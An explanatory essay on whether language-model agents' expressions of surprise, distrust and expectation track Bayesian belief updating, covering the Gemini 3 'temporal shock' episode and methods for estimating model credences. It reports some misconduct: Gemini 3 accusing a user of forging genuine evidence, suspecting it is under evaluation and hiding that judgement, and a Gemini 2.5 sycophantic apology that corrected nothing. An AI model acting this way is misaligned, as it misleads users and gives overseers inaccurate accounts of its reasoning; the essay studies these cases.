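# Whether language-model agents' statements of surprise and trust reflect probabilistic belief updating

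## What it means for an agent's words to reflect its beliefs

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which search the web, execute code and work through tasks over many steps. As they work, agents often write that a test result was surprising, that a file should have held something else, or that a web page looks unreliable. A person who makes such remarks is normally describing a credence (a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1) or a change in one. To test whether a language model's remarks do the same, researchers need a way to estimate the model's credences without relying on those remarks.

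In a well-known case from November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its public release. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it replied that this was wrong. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a long review of the model, quotes Karpathy's account. When he supplied articles and images from 2025, the model replied that they were all fake and that he had made them with generative AI. It listed the "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries and cited tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy later realised that he had left the model's web search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model searched and changed its answer.

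After the search, Gemini 3 conceded its mistake as emphatically as it had refused to before. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes a screenshot in which the model wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." It added that until the search it had been "completely convinced I was in the past", and it apologised for gaslighting Karpathy. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), which credits the phrase "temporal shock" to Karpathy, reports that the model then remarked on Nvidia's valuation of 4.54 trillion dollars and the Philadelphia Eagles' win over the Kansas City Chiefs.

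In the exchange, the model expresses expectation, distrust and surprise. A statement of expectation reports a credence the model held before seeing some evidence, as when it wrote that it had thought the year was 2024. A statement of distrust is about a source. When the model called the articles fake, it implied that Karpathy would have shown them whether or not the year was 2025, so they were poor evidence about the date. A statement of surprise relates an observation to the model's earlier credences, and is accurate only if the observation was improbable given those credences.

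It also matters when the model made each statement. During the quarrel it asserted the date outright, which was at least a statement about the present. It wrote "Completely convinced I was in the past" after the search, to describe an earlier state. The phrase is slightly odd, because anyone who thinks it is 2024 takes 2024 for the present. It fits the viewpoint of someone who knows the correct date and is looking back over the conversation.

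Storyboard18 also reports that Karpathy said an AI system does not experience emotion, however shocked it appears. He may well be right, but the point about credences doesn't depend on it. A weather service can assign a low probability to snow, observe snow and revise its forecast, whether or not it feels anything.

### How a model comes to write such things

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

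p(reply | text so far) = p(t₁ | text so far) × p(t₂ | text so far, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | text so far, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

These token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next. A high probability for "2024" after the words "the current year is" might reflect an estimate of the date, or only how that phrase tended to end in the model's training text. Any claim that a quantity inside a model is a degree of belief about the world needs a separate argument.

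Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numerical parameters so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing stops at some date. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 18 November 2025, about ten months later. The model's output to Karpathy differed slightly from the documentation, stating that its data "clearly ended in 2024". A model's account of itself is generated text like the rest of its output. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further, using example conversations and rewards for replies that graders prefer, until the model behaves like an assistant.

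Pretraining and post-training can both shape how a model writes about belief without giving it any beliefs. Pretraining text contains many people who stubbornly defend a position, discover that they were wrong and apologise abjectly. Post-training can reward apologising or sounding sure, largely regardless of what the model has computed about the facts.

As the network processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer produces the token probabilities. If a model has credences, they have to lie in the activations or in the way the parameters turn one set of activations into the next. Researchers can record and alter activations, a kind of access nobody has to a human witness. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Traces are also output, generated token by token, although they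 can look like a direct view of the computation. Users often see only a summary of them.

A model becomes an agent mostly through the software around it. The software gives the model tools by watching its output for requests, such as a web search, carrying them out and pasting the results back into the text. This repeats over many turns, and the accumulated text serves as memory. The model's parameters do not change while it is in use, so any difference between the model at the first turn and at the twentieth comes from the text it has received and produced in between. By the time Gemini 3 described its earlier conviction, the whole quarrel with Karpathy was in its input. It could have written the description as a newcomer would, by reading the conversation and inferring what whoever wrote those refusals must have thought.

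The text includes a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Karpathy guessed that he had received an early version of the model with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt carried an old date, the refusal is better evidence of how the model weighs a developer's instructions against a user's claims than of any belief it held before reading the prompt.

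An outdated prompt can't fully explain this behaviour, however. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, saw it with a prompt that gave the correct date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* she describes asking the model to edit her nonfiction. The model's trace treated 18 November 2025 as a future date and included a plan to handle the piece as a "purely fictional scenario". *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* also relays the experience of another user, Williawa, who found that the model expressed doubt about the date in a substantial fraction of sessions in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In those sessions it even questioned web search results, which had led it to accept the date in Karpathy's conversation.

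### Bayes' rule in odds form

To ask whether a model changed its mind in the right way, one needs a standard for the right way. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the credence in the claim divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

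posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, writing H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.01 that the year is 2025, and a user shows it an article dated November 2025. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a user producing such an article if the year is 2025, and 0.05 if it is not, since the user would have to have faked it. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so the odds that the year is 2025 rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, and the credence rises to about 0.09. The model should still put the odds that the article is fake at about ten to one.

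Now the model runs a search that returns pages of current headlines. It assigns these headlines a probability 1,000 times higher if the year is 2025 than if it is not. Assume also that the headlines and the article are independent given the year. The odds that the year is 2025 become 10,000 to 99, and the model's credence rises to about 0.99.

The numbers are invented, but they follow the same pattern as Karpathy's conversation, a stubborn refusal followed by an abrupt reversal. Both can be correct responses to the evidence, at least for an agent with reason to give little weight to anything provided by someone it suspects of forgery. Bayes' rule also doesn't specify what an agent should believe at the start. A model can be badly wrong about the year and still update correctly, so accuracy and updating need separate tests.

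A model with no credence about the date could have produced the same transcript by continuing the argument the way such arguments usually go.

### Four conditions

For an agent's statements of expectation, distrust and surprise to reflect probabilistic belief updating, four things have to be true:

1. The model has something that works as a credence.
2. That credence changes roughly as Bayes' rule requires when evidence arrives.
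3. The agent's words vary with the change.
4. The words vary because of the change.

These can fail separately, except that without a credence the other three have no subject matter.

A credence affects behaviour in more than one situation. Someone who thinks it is 2024 will date a letter accordingly, work out people's ages from that year and decline a bet that it is 2025. In a model, one would look for a similar influence on its answers to differently worded questions and on its actions. The reports on Gemini 3 are hard to interpret on this point. The model decided in its trace to treat Blair's newsletter as fiction, then returned the edits she had asked for. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes that the reply contained no hint of that judgement. The model may have held a steady credence that the piece was fictional, which made no difference to copy-editing, or the line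 in the trace may have been unconnected to anything else.

A model's stated confidence, meaning the probability it gives in its own words, does not settle whether its words reflect its beliefs. Blair reports that the model often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment at 99% or more. Yet when she asked during a casual coding task for the probability that it was in an evaluation (a test set up by its developers or others), the answers ranged from 10% to 65%. In odds, that is from 1 to 9 up to nearly 2 to 1, a factor of about 17. A spread that wide could mean that the model has an underlying estimate that responds to details of the conversation, or that it has no stable estimate.

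An agent can have a credence and still fail the requirement to update it by Bayes' rule. Blair also found that the model would often search for signs that it was in a simulation and often come away more convinced that it was. This pattern is compatible with Bayes' rule. Before a search, a Bayesian cannot expect the results to raise a credence on average, but many small rises can balance a rare steep fall. Detecting a violation would require the credence before and after each search, together with the probability of the results under each hypothesis, which anecdotes don't provide. Blair conjectures that Google trained the model so heavily on evaluations that it starts with too high a prior on anything being one. In that case the prior would be wrong, but the updating might still be sound.

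An agent's words can also fail to match whatever change has occurred in its beliefs. The clearest example involves an earlier model and comes from a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. The user noticed that the model's trace described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to a "system clock issue" on the user's machine. The user quoted this back and asked what day the model thought it was. The model's reply began "You are absolutely right!", although the user had asserted nothing about the date, and apologised for a complete error. It then placed April 2025 "only about a year from now", still writing as if it were 2024. This is one forum post, but it shows that a model can apologise for an error without correcting it.

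An agent's words can match its changes in credence even when it reasons badly. A model that overreacted to every search result, and described each overreaction accurately, would meet the condition on words but fail the one on Bayes' rule. Readers could still rely on its remarks to learn what it currently believes, but they would have to be careful about adopting those beliefs.

The causal condition is the hardest to check, because one event can produce both a change in credence and the words that seem to express it. When search results for November 2025 arrived in Karpathy's conversation, they may have shifted the model's internal estimate of the date. The transcript also now contained a long argument in which one party accused the other of forgery, followed by proof that the accuser was wrong. In human writing, embarrassment and apology very often come next. A model that had learned how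 surprised people write would predict that continuation from the transcript alone. Its words and credence would then change together in every such conversation, even though the credence did not cause the words.

The Gemini 3 episode, taken alone, therefore establishes none of the four conditions. Nobody estimated the model's credence about the date before or after the search, so there is nothing to compare its words with. The transcript would read the same whether all the conditions held or none did. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to change only the credence or only the words. They can alter the model's internal credence and leave the text alone, or write a transcript in which astonishment is the expected response to something the model had considered highly probable all along.

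## What counts as a degree of belief in a language model

An experimenter who wants to change a model's credence without changing its words has to know which quantity in the model is the credence, and nobody has settled this. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to these models mean it literally, and that the models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that even if the models have credences, the usual techniques for measuring them may not track them. Several competing definitions can give one model different credences in the same claim.

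### The probability of a sentence

The simplest candidate for a model's degree of belief in a claim, the probability it assigns to a sentence stating that claim, instead measures how likely a writer is to produce those words. Adding "or Proust was German" to "Paris is in France" makes the string less likely, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, even though the longer claim is at least as likely to be true.

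Wording and popularity also make it harder to treat a string's probability as a degree of belief. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes a problem that Holtzman and colleagues identified in 2021. The probability of one answer splits among variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so the most likely string may not be the right answer. Writers also repeat popular falsehoods and leave many obvious truths unstated.

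In an example with invented numbers, a model given the words "The Great Wall of China is" assigns a probability of 0.004 to "visible from the Moon", which is a myth, and 0.0002 to "invisible from the Moon". A researcher who compared only these two strings would calculate a credence in the myth of 0.004 / 0.0042, or about 0.95. But when the researcher asks, "Is it the case that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon?", the model assigns 0.54 to "No" and 0.06 to "Yes". Both sets of numbers can be good predictions of text, because many writers repeat the myth in passing, while those who ask the question usually go on to debunk it.

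### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build their definition on the answer to the question. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. Let as(p) be the total probability of every reply that assents when someone asks "Is it the case that p?", such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Let ds(p) be the total for every reply that dissents. The model's credence in p is then

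cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The division excludes replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. Suppose that in the Great Wall example a further 0.30 of the probability goes to dissenting replies like "Not at all", and the last 0.10 to replies that avoid the question. The credence is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.84), or about 0.07. Hofweber and colleagues also offer an approximation that counts only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

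Hofweber and colleagues don't count replies such as "I am quite sure that p" as assent. If they did, the model's expressions of certainty would help determine its credence, and nobody could ask whether those expressions fit the credence. The definition also doesn't require coherence (agreement with the rules of probability). A model's credences in p and its negation may add up to more than one. Hofweber and colleagues would count that against the model's rationality and keep the definition.

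This account is attractive because it gives a number for any claim, using probabilities the model already computes. But the number is still a prediction about text. Hofweber and colleagues say that their method captures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to lie.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that every model has beliefs for the formula to measure. Unlike an imagining, a belief is defective if it is false. After pretraining alone, a model's internal states serve to predict text, so a false picture of the world that predicted text well would not be defective. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states, though they concede that graders reward what the graders think is true. They also argue that Bayesian updating does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. That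 is harder to defend for an agent with web search, whose input depends on the state of the world much as a camera feed does.

### Revisable credences in an artificial language

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, avoided most of the complications of English by inventing a language with 200 names and two relations, R and S, which behave like "less than" and "greater than". Every sentence consists of a name, a relation and another name. A model's credence in aRb is the probability it gives to R when the relation is left blank. No sentence is longer or catchier than another, so the probability a model gives to a sentence as a string is nearly the probability it gives to the sentence being true.

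Betz and Richardson trained a small model on each of 60 collections of text. Each collection contained 100,000 texts written by 15 simulated authors with consistent opinions about the order of the names. The models' credences were not coherent. For instance, they depended on the order in which the preceding text listed two statements. In some models, more than 15% of the tested cases also violated a transitivity requirement that the credence in aRc be at least the product of the credences in aRb and bRc.

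An earlier paper, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, attributes such failures to a kind of voting, in which a pretrained model adopts each sentence in proportion to the share of authors who endorse it. Suppose three authors rank the names a<b<c, b<c<a and c<a<b. Two of the three endorse a<b, two endorse b<c, and only one endorses a<c. A model that matched these shares would have credences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. It would break the transitivity requirement, since 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which exceeds 1/3. Yet the three credences are coherent, because they are an average of consistent opinions. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that transitivity in this form is not a law of probability, so the dependence on order is better evidence of incoherence than the 15% figure.

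They then had each model write texts starting from its strongest beliefs and train on those texts. The credences became more coherent over 300 steps of this self-training. When they introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on, the models came to believe it fully, and their other credences moved towards the values implied by their earlier conditional credences. But the conditional credences also shifted, which Bayes' rule does not allow. Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Without self-training, the models still adopted the new statement but became badly incoherent.

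Betz and Richardson claim only that suitably trained models can hold degrees of belief and revise them rationally, and a single example is enough to show that. Their example is fairly good, because the numbers behaved in many ways as credences should. As they point out, though, they used small models and a toy language. The result is also limited as evidence about agents, because these models learned the new statement by changing their parameters, and an agent's parameters stay fixed while it is in use.

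### Credence as a representation the model uses

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's activations. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from activations, might recover how true the model takes a sentence to be. They set out four requirements for calling what the probe recovers a belief, and a representation can meet each of them by degrees.

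- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it obeys the rules of logic and probability, extends to combinations of sentences, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation in producing its output, so that altering the representation changes what the model writes in the way a change of belief would.

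Meeting only one of the requirements is weak evidence of belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe can also satisfy coherence by tracking "most Westerners believe this" instead of "this is true", because the two behave much alike logically.

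Their best argument answers the objection that a language model only predicts sequences. They reply that people who say this confuse what a system is for with how it works. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This does not quite answer Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a pretrained model may contain an accurate picture of the world but deny that the picture is aimed at truth. Tracking the truth seems to be enough for interpreting an agent's remarks, though. If an internal state rose and fell with the evidence and shaped the output, "I doubt it" would be informative whatever the model was trained to do.

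There may be no representation that meets all four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in results by Marks and Tegmark, where the direction in the activations that separates true from false differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Use is hard to test because true beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive, and its output looks different in each case. The requirements also apply only to a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time, so any test of updating would have to specify this.

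### Credence as a guide to decisions

Game theorists define a player's belief as a probability distribution over whatever the player cannot observe, such as an opponent's card. The distribution must be sufficient for choosing the best move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, apply this definition by training probes to predict the hidden facts of a game from a model's activations just before it moves. Researchers can then compare the predictions with the true facts, and sometimes with exact Bayesian probabilities.

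But a probe trained to predict the truth finds the best information available in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, so much of the information went unused. Hofweber and colleagues offer a relevant comparison with tracks in the snow, which carry information about wildlife even though the snow knows nothing. The activations do contain more than a record of the moves, since a similar predictor working from the raw history stayed near chance on the opponent's type. Even so, Sobotka and colleagues accept that their "internal beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

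An older tradition, going back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, infers credences from choices. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. The advantage of this approach is that credences affect behaviour by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. They also considered model behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, but that objection applies less to an agent that decides which files to open and which tests to run.

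It is still hard to infer a credence from a decision when preferences are unknown. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the credence in disease exceeds 0.1, so the decision to treat fits a credence of 0.2 as well as one of 0.9. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, devised a test that works without knowing the preferences. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that among patients to whom the model gives a probability of 0.3, it diagnoses the condition in 60% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The model must be using information that its stated probability doesn't reflect, so no rational agent with a credence of 0.3 would behave this way, whatever its preferences.

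If a model fails the test, either its stated number is not a credence or the model is not a rational agent, but the test does not show which. Passing shows less, as Yamin and colleagues note, because a program that reported random numbers and acted at random would also pass. Winning games does not show that a model's beliefs are well calibrated either. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of play under hidden information, reports that a model can win a game while its stated confidence about the hidden fact is far out of line with how often it is right.

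### The simulation objection

All these definitions treat credences as belonging to the model. A rival view is that the model produces characters, and any credences belong to them. In the terms used by *Heads or Tails* (2025), a simulator produces a simulacrum, which is a likeness of some referent. The assistant that writes "I was surprised" would be a simulacrum, and its surprise would not belong to the model, just as Hamlet's doubts do not belong to the actor. The best argument for this view is that changing the prompt can make the same model deny a claim it had affirmed.

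*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers whether a character could have a mind of its own. The question arises for interpretationists, who hold that something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it makes sense of its behaviour. When Roberta plays a queen in a game with Callum, he can predict the queen's actions from the queen's beliefs. But he can also explain them by Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about how the queen would behave, so he doesn't need to posit a second mind. The dispute is over whether anything in a language model plays Roberta's role.

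Playing an ignorant character well requires knowledge, and this is the hardest fact for the simulation view to accommodate. A simulator has to track what its character gets wrong, and whatever does the tracking is a candidate for the model's own credence.

### Three hard cases

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth-probe scores as a candidate measure of belief. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and scored false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. A score of 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompting the model to play a character changed its answers but had little effect on the scores. Training on 300 in-character examples raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims in 14.2%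 of challenges. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.124, and the model defended the claims in 62.3% of challenges.

On the assent account, a model playing Darwin has a high credence in the aether because it answers "yes". The formula measures the model together with its prompt. The probe results suggest that something beneath the character stays largely unchanged, which counts against the view that there are only characters. They also suggest that training can narrow the gap between the character and what lies beneath it. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The character does have some effect on the probe scores. Under every method, the scores held up better for false claims that the figure would have accepted than for comparable ones the figure would have rejected.

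A model told to argue that a defendant is guilty will assent to his guilt while it plays that role, and the assent formula would count this as belief. An internal representation might be a better measure, because the model could use a belief that the defendant is probably innocent to avoid the weak points in its case. The model's choices are informative only if they fall outside the assignment, such as whether it recommends an appeal when the user later asks for candid advice. Asking that question in a fresh conversation, as Yamin and colleagues do, removes both the instruction to argue and everything the model wrote while following it, so the answer may reflect a different state from the one the model was in while arguing.

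Paraphrase raises another problem for the assent account. If a model says yes to "Is seven larger than two?" and no to "Is two smaller than seven?", the formula gives two numbers for one claim. When credences in a claim and its negation don't add up to one, this can be treated as irrationality, because they are credences in different claims, but two credences in the same claim leave cr(p) without a definite value. Averaging over wordings would give a result that depends on which wordings the researcher chose. Herrmann and Levinstein treat such instability as a failure of coherence, and so as a reason to doubt that the model has a belief on the matter or that the probe has found it. On the choice account, a researcher would check whether the model's actions also vary with the wording.

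### Which measurement has authority

Suppose an agent runs a test, sees it fail and writes that it had expected a pass. Just before the run, the assent formula gave a credence of 0.8 that the test would pass, a probe gave 0.3, and the agent had already written code to handle a failure. The agent's remark is accurate on the assent account. It is inaccurate on Herrmann and Levinstein's account if the probe meets their requirements, and if no representation meets them, the agent had no belief to report. A game theorist would treat the 0.3 as information available to the agent and compare it with the probability that the evidence supported. A follower of Ramsey would give the most weight to the failure-handling code, but a careful programmer might write such code even with a credence of 0.8, so only a pattern over many choices would settle the question. On the simulation view, the 0.8 could be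 the character's credence and the 0.3 something the model tracks to play that character.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree in practice. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence that gave the right answer but rested on guesswork or vague memory. The models' confidence rose slightly when measured by token probability or repeated sampling, but did not change significantly when the models stated it in words. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found that models' stated beliefs about a hidden card or state agreed with their moves at little better than chance. They decline to infer anything about internal beliefs because the two prompts described the opponent differently.

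The probability of assent is a weak standard for testing whether an agent's words reflect its credences, because it is itself a probability of words. Post-training that made a model sound more certain could raise both its probability of answering "yes" and the certainty it expresses, so the two would agree without any change in how the model represented the facts. An internal representation shown to affect the model's behavior and a consistent pattern of choices are both more independent standards. Both are harder to obtain, and finding the internal representation requires access to the model's activations, which people who see only its output don't have.

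## How degrees of belief are estimated

Researchers estimate a language model's credences from its token probabilities, the numbers it states, its repeated answers, its activations or its choices. These five methods require different kinds of access to the model, and their different biases can lead to different estimates for the same claim. For example, an agent has repaired a program and is about to run a test on it, and a researcher wants to know the agent's credence that the test will pass. All figures for this agent are illustrative.

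### Token probabilities

The researcher pauses the agent, adds "The test will pass. True or false?" to its text, and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.62 and "False" 0.18, which leaves 0.20 for other replies. The shorter formula from Hofweber and colleagues, with these words in place of "yes" and "no", gives

credence = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)) = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18) = 0.775

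Before dividing, the researcher must add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), for example, sums those of "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front. It also reports that models trained to follow instructions put almost all their probability on the expected options. If as much as 0.20 fell on other answers, that would therefore suggest that the question needs rewording.

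A question such as "Which line of the program is faulty?" has no fixed list of answers. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, but this gives long answers lower probabilities than short ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which raises the product to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. If an answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is about 0.66 and the corrected score is 0.9. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the score is an average per token, so the scores of rival answers can add up to more than one.

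Token probabilities are not available for every model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could use them for Llama 3 8B, whose parameters are public, but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A model may also assign extra probability to one answer word regardless of the claim. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the question with the opposite claim, "The test will fail", on a fresh copy of the agent's text. If the formula gives 0.775 for the original claim and 0.35 for the opposite, the two credences add up to 1.125 instead of 1. If the sums for many unrelated pairs of claims exceed 1 by a similar amount, a general bias towards "True" is a more likely explanation than incoherent beliefs about this test. Averaging 0.775 with 1 − 0.35 roughly cancels the bias and gives about 0.71.

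Reasoning traces also distort token probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers and the trace ends with "so the test should pass", the next token is almost certain to be "True", even if the trace favored neither answer a paragraph earlier. The token probability then measures little more than whether the answer follows from the trace.

### Stated numbers

A researcher can also ask the model to rate its confidence on a numerical scale. On a scale from l to u, a reply of c corresponds to a credence of (c − l) / (u − l), so 17 on a scale from 0 to 20 becomes 0.85. This method works with any model that produces text.

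Models' confidence ratings cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions.

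High ratings are expected when a model rates an answer it has just chosen, and these models were right on roughly 70% to 80% of the questions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it rated at 100, and when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings stayed near the top. The models seem to have given familiar high numbers without fitting their confidence to the scale.

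Rounding makes it hard to measure changes of belief. Suppose the agent's credence rises from 0.93 to 0.97 but it states 95% both times. Its odds have gone from about 13 to 1 to about 32 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.4 has not changed the stated number. A stated 100% is worse, because it corresponds to infinite odds, which no evidence can lower under Bayes' rule. Researchers usually cap such answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat anything above 0.9999 as 0.9999 when they fit their statistical model. That is reasonable for fitting, but the odds before an update then depend on the researcher's choice of cap.

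Dai and Wang found that ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones a little better than ratings from 0 to 100. On their efficiency measure, where 1 means the ratings capture all the available information, the coarser scale raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than either. Some researchers instead ask a model for several estimates and a weight for each, which can show that its belief is divided among them.

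### From words to numbers

Agents rarely give a percentage unless asked. They write that a test is "likely" to pass or that a result is "doubtful", and researchers have to convert these phrases to probabilities to compare them with a measured credence.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States to interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and judged how probable the speaker thought the statement was, in steps of five percentage points. The statements concerned strangers' pets, flights and preferences, so that participants would have no opinions of their own to confuse with the speaker's.

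As a group, people ordered the phrases consistently but did not agree closely on numbers. Someone who gave the most popular number for each phrase would have matched 27.6% of the other responses on average, while a typical participant matched 17.6%. A phrase like "likely" therefore corresponds to a distribution of probabilities, and a researcher who replaces it with a single number loses that spread. An agent that switches from "likely" to "probable" may not have expressed any change in its degree of belief.

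Belem and colleagues put the same questions to ten language models. Seven matched the human responses better than individual people did. Gemini reached 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%, while Gemma 2B, a very small model, reached 8.1%. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

The models did worse when they had their own information about the claim. Belem and colleagues replaced the statements about strangers' pets with trivia, but still asked what the speaker believed. Half the trivia was false, such as the claim that Mars is the planet nearest the sun. Six of the better models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For the word "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

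When a language model scores an agent's phrases, its own credence about the event may seriously bias the scores. If the model assigns a low probability to a test passing, it may score "possible" as 20%, but if it assigns a high probability, it may score the same word as 60%. When the scorer is the same model as the agent, its scores could agree with the agent's credence simply because that credence influenced the scoring. The scorer would then have produced the match the researcher finds between the agent's words and beliefs.

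Raters could score expressions of surprise in a similar way. They would read, for example, "Maria writes that she is surprised her neighbour sold the car", and estimate the probability Maria gave to the sale beforehand. They would do the same for phrases such as "as expected" and "oddly enough", with the events shuffled among the phrases so that no phrase always accompanies an unlikely event.

Raters need to answer two questions about an expression of distrust, because it concerns how a source's reports depend on the truth. If Maria says that a website looks unreliable, raters would estimate how likely she thinks the site would be to make a given claim if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Hypothetical answers of 0.6 and 0.4 imply a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the site's report should change her belief in the claim only slightly. For a site she trusts, answers of 0.6 and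 0.02 would imply a ratio of 30. If raters' estimates for a phrase varied very widely, its meaning would be too imprecise to test against a model's credences.

### Repeated sampling

Software usually picks a model's tokens at random, so the same question can receive different answers. A researcher can ask the question many times, starting from the same text each time, and count how often each answer appears. Keeling and Street give the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 40 trials out of 100 and other directors in the rest, which suggests a credence of about 0.40 that Fincher directed it.

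With few trials the raw proportion is unreliable, and it can come out at exactly 0 or 1. The Beta-Bernoulli estimate deals with both problems. The researcher treats each answer as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and starts with a Beta distribution over that bias. A Beta(1, 1) distribution is uniform, so every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. After k answers of "true" in n trials, the distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and its mean is

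estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose the agent is asked whether the test will also pass on an older operating system, and it answers "true" in 6 of 30 trials. The distribution becomes Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 7/32, or 0.22, compared with a raw proportion of 0.20. Its standard deviation is about 0.07, so the trials leave a good deal of uncertainty. If all 30 answers had been "false", the estimate would have been 1/32, or 0.03. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising hypotheses, estimates credences this way.

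The uniform prior and the spread describe the researcher's uncertainty about how often the model answers "true", and the model may have no such uncertainty.

Sampling needs only text output, but the result depends on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. At a temperature of 1, the software chooses tokens with the model's own probabilities. At other values, it raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales them. In the earlier example, "True" and "False" had probabilities of 0.62 and 0.18. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both, so the share of "True" among these two answers rises from 0.775 to 0.92. At zero, the answer is always "True", and 30 trials would give an estimate of 31/32, even though the model is the same.

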